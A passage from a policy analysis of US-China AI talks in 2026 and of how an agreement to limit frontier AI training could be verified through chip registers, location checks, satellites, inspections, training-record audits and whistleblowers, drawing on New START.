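China's behaviour gives this reading some support. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, and on 20 November Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders from the Chinese", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing expected the next two years to settle everything, it would presumably buy every H200 it could get, so it seems to be preparing for a longer contest. However, Chinese companies could rent or smuggle better chips until recently, so turning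 down H200s may not have slowed them much.

Chinese companies also spend about a seventh as much on AI infrastructure as American ones. That could reflect modest aims or a shortage of chips to buy. Official priorities can also change. If automated AI research gave American companies a sudden advantage, Beijing would have a strong reason to pool China's chips and try to catch up.

### The rules Chinese developers already face

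China has regulated AI services for longer than the United States, though some American opponents of regulation talk as if Chinese developers faced no rules. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of certain recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing.

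A technical standard from 2024 describes the test. The company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second. Much of the standard concerns political content, but it also covers discrimination, privacy and the legality of the training data.

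Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to improve its monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

These rules can delay a Chinese release, but they don't limit how much compute a developer uses in training or how far it automates AI research. The Interim Measures expressly exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally to build the next one.

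The rules do give Beijing a filing system and officials with experience testing models, so it could introduce a licence for large training runs fairly quickly. Foreign governments would still need their own way to check that the licence was being enforced, because a regulator that answers to the Communist Party can relax a rule without telling anyone.

### What the two governments have agreed

The current talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Guo said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

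Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the summit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

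The more practical result was a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed it on 26 September and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But they did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

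In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods. He also expected an exchange on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reports. He described neither as agreed, and neither would require anyone to develop AI more slowly.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that their understanding on human involvement in military decisions also rules out autonomous AI in major military actions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* and Rediff both say that China's state news agency reported a more general appeal from Xi for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

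| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Government dialogue on AI** | Established in September | Agreed in May |
| **Channel for AI incidents** | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| **Exchange of testing methods** | Bessent expects it | None reported |
| **Human control of AI in general** | Trump says both leaders think guardrails are good | Xi called for joint work on it |
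| **Humans in military decisions** | Bessent says the leaders agreed on 19 November | None reported |
| **Slower AI development** | No commitment | No commitment |

Bessent's account of the military understanding may well be correct, since it fits what Xi said in public. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower version, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

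Much depends on what counts as a "major" action and as human involvement. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve a machine's target list is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

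Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Both countries could fully honour the understanding and still build AI as fast as they can.

Trump and Xi signed a peace declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin the same day. It covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

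The nuclear part is still relevant to AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks but not to negotiations on reducing weapons, which it has long refused because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Meanwhile, it is expanding that arsenal towards a projected 1,000 warheads by 2030. China also has much less compute than the United States, so if Beijing applies the same reasoning to AI, it will readily discuss accidents and warnings but resist any limit that would preserve that gap.

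Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists deregulation, energy security and new technologies as the main topics. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the two sides to prefer easier subjects such as farm trade (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). By early December neither government had proposed putting a slowdown on the agenda.

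### Registering and locating chips

If the two countries agreed to limit training, each would have to find out where the other's chips were, whether they were running and what they were computing. The usual starting point is a register. Every advanced chip would have a serial number, and its maker, seller and owner would report each transfer.

Inspectors could check the register by sampling chips at random. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The same sample size would work for a register of one million chips or ten million.

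Sampling cannot find chips that nobody registered, such as those already smuggled into China. Foreign inspectors would have to count new Chinese chips as they leave SMIC's factories. Owners could also report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips. Manufacturers already track serial numbers, but no international register exists.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If an owner moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at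 least 17 milliseconds.

This method is nearly ready. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that could report a chip's location. An owner might cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and leaving it in another device near the server, so the key needs tamper-resistant hardware. If the owner disconnects the chip, it stops responding, and inspectors can treat it as missing.

Beijing may object to chip tracking more than engineers do. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Beijing might be more receptive to a scheme that tracked both countries' chips, but American companies would then have to let China know where their chips are.

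### Satellites and power

Satellites are the most readily available way to check because using them requires nobody's permission. Their images can show a data centre's construction, cooling equipment and substation, and infrared cameras can detect its waste heat. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because, at the power draw Sastry and colleagues give, the chips use about 125 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

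Smaller clusters are easier to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which one published analysis describes as detectable, would need about 12.5 megawatts, or 0.0004 per cent of China's generating capacity. An operator could put the chips underground, place them next to an aluminium smelter that already uses hundreds of megawatts, or spread them over several ordinary data centres.

Satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a model or doing other work. The electricity company's records might give a hint, because thousands of chips training one model tend to speed up and pause together, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. But operators can smooth the load with batteries or dummy calculations, and foreigners would need China's cooperation to get the records.

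### Inspecting data centres

Unlike satellites, visitors can count the chips, compare them with the register and look at the cables connecting them, which matter because large training runs usually need very fast connections. Such visits need no new technology, so governments could start them now if they agreed to.

Occasional visits would miss a lot, though. Suppose one of 50 large data centres is being used for a forbidden training run that lasts five months. If inspectors visit 18 different sites a year at random, they reach seven or eight in that time and have a 15 per cent chance of choosing the right one. Even if they do, the operator may be able to stop the run and load a permitted program before they reach the machines.

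More visits, shorter notice or permanent monitoring equipment would raise the odds of detecting a violation. Permanent equipment would also worry the owner most, because a device that measures traffic between chips might be used to steal a model, and a data centre that serves customers holds their private data.

### Checking the records of a training run

Training records could show what the chips had computed. In one approach, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, together with the code and data used in between, and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights but would no longer match if anyone altered them later. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on chips they trust and compare the results with the saved copies.

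This takes little extra computation if the developer has falsified many intervals. If 5 per cent are false, rerunning 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. In a run with 6,000 intervals, that would add 1 per cent to the total computation.

Inspectors also have to make sure the records cover everything the chips did. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the owner can account for only 90 per cent of them, the missing 10²⁴ would be enough for a run at the ceiling in the earlier treaty example, and a lower ceiling would require more precise accounting.

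Nobody has yet used such a system to police an agreement between governments. One difficulty is that two chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors must allow a small margin of error. Another is that neither China nor America would want to rely on the other's chips for the rerun.

Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model spends most of its time generating answers, just as it does when serving customers. A cheat could record the work as serving customers and leave out the small updates to the weights. Inspectors would need evidence of where the answers went. Records don't help with hidden chips, so this method relies on the register and the satellites to find the chips first.

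### Whistleblowers

People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses, including a secret plan before any chips are running. A large training run needs researchers, engineers and electricians, any of whom might talk. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If fear lowers each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent.

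Whistleblowing is much less reliable in China. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. China revised its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of information, and a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret project could go to prison. An agreement could require both countries to protect people who report violations to a joint body, but a Chinese engineer might reasonably distrust that promise. A government could also give the work to a small military team and tell each member as little as possible.

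Intelligence agencies fill part of this gap by recruiting sources and intercepting messages. These methods don't require an agreement, but a government that learns something this way may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source.

### What New START can teach

The closest precedent is New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It combined several of these methods. The two sides exchanged lists twice a year, with a unique identifier for every missile and bomber. Each could watch the other by satellite and make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Neither had to trust the other's lists, because the next inspection might expose a false entry.

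AI chips would be harder to police than the missiles and bombers covered by New START. Each party to that treaty had hundreds of these weapons at military bases, while China has millions of AI chips, mostly held by private companies. Inspectors can also learn most of what the treaty requires them to know by confirming that a missile is present. Finding a chip would not show how it is used, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

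The two governments would also have to keep renegotiating a cap on training operations, because it would restrict them less as algorithms improved. The cap of 1,550 warheads, by contrast, restricted the United States and Russia about as much in 2020 as it had in 2011.

New START also depended on political goodwill. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that American officials want any replacement to include China.

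### How sure would each side have to be?

No method has to be perfect, because one can catch what another misses. If three methods each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation in a year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. In practice their failures overlap. For example, a well-hidden military site could be missing from the register and go unnoticed by both satellites and inspectors.

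Suppose Washington starts out thinking it as likely as not that China is complying. If the checks catch a cheat with probability *d* each year and a year passes without an alarm, Washington should raise its estimate to 1/(2 − *d*):

| Chance of catching a cheat in a year (*d*) | Confidence in China after one clean year |
|---|---|
| **25%** | 57% |
| **50%** | 67% |
| **75%** | 80% |
| **90%** | 91% |

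In the assurance game described earlier, the United States had to be more than 50 per cent sure of China's restraint, or more than 90 per cent if losing would be catastrophic. So weak checks are enough for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be tolerable, but someone who agrees with Bessent needs checks that catch about nine cheats in ten. Beijing would have to make the same calculation about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

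Checks can also raise false alarms about a country that is complying. Suppose they catch half of all violations in a year but raise a false alarm against a complying country 5 per cent of the time. If Washington was 90 per cent sure that China was complying before an alarm, it should still see a 47 per cent chance of that afterwards. Each government would need the right to demand a further inspection within days, before the other side's explanation or its own suspicion led to retaliation.
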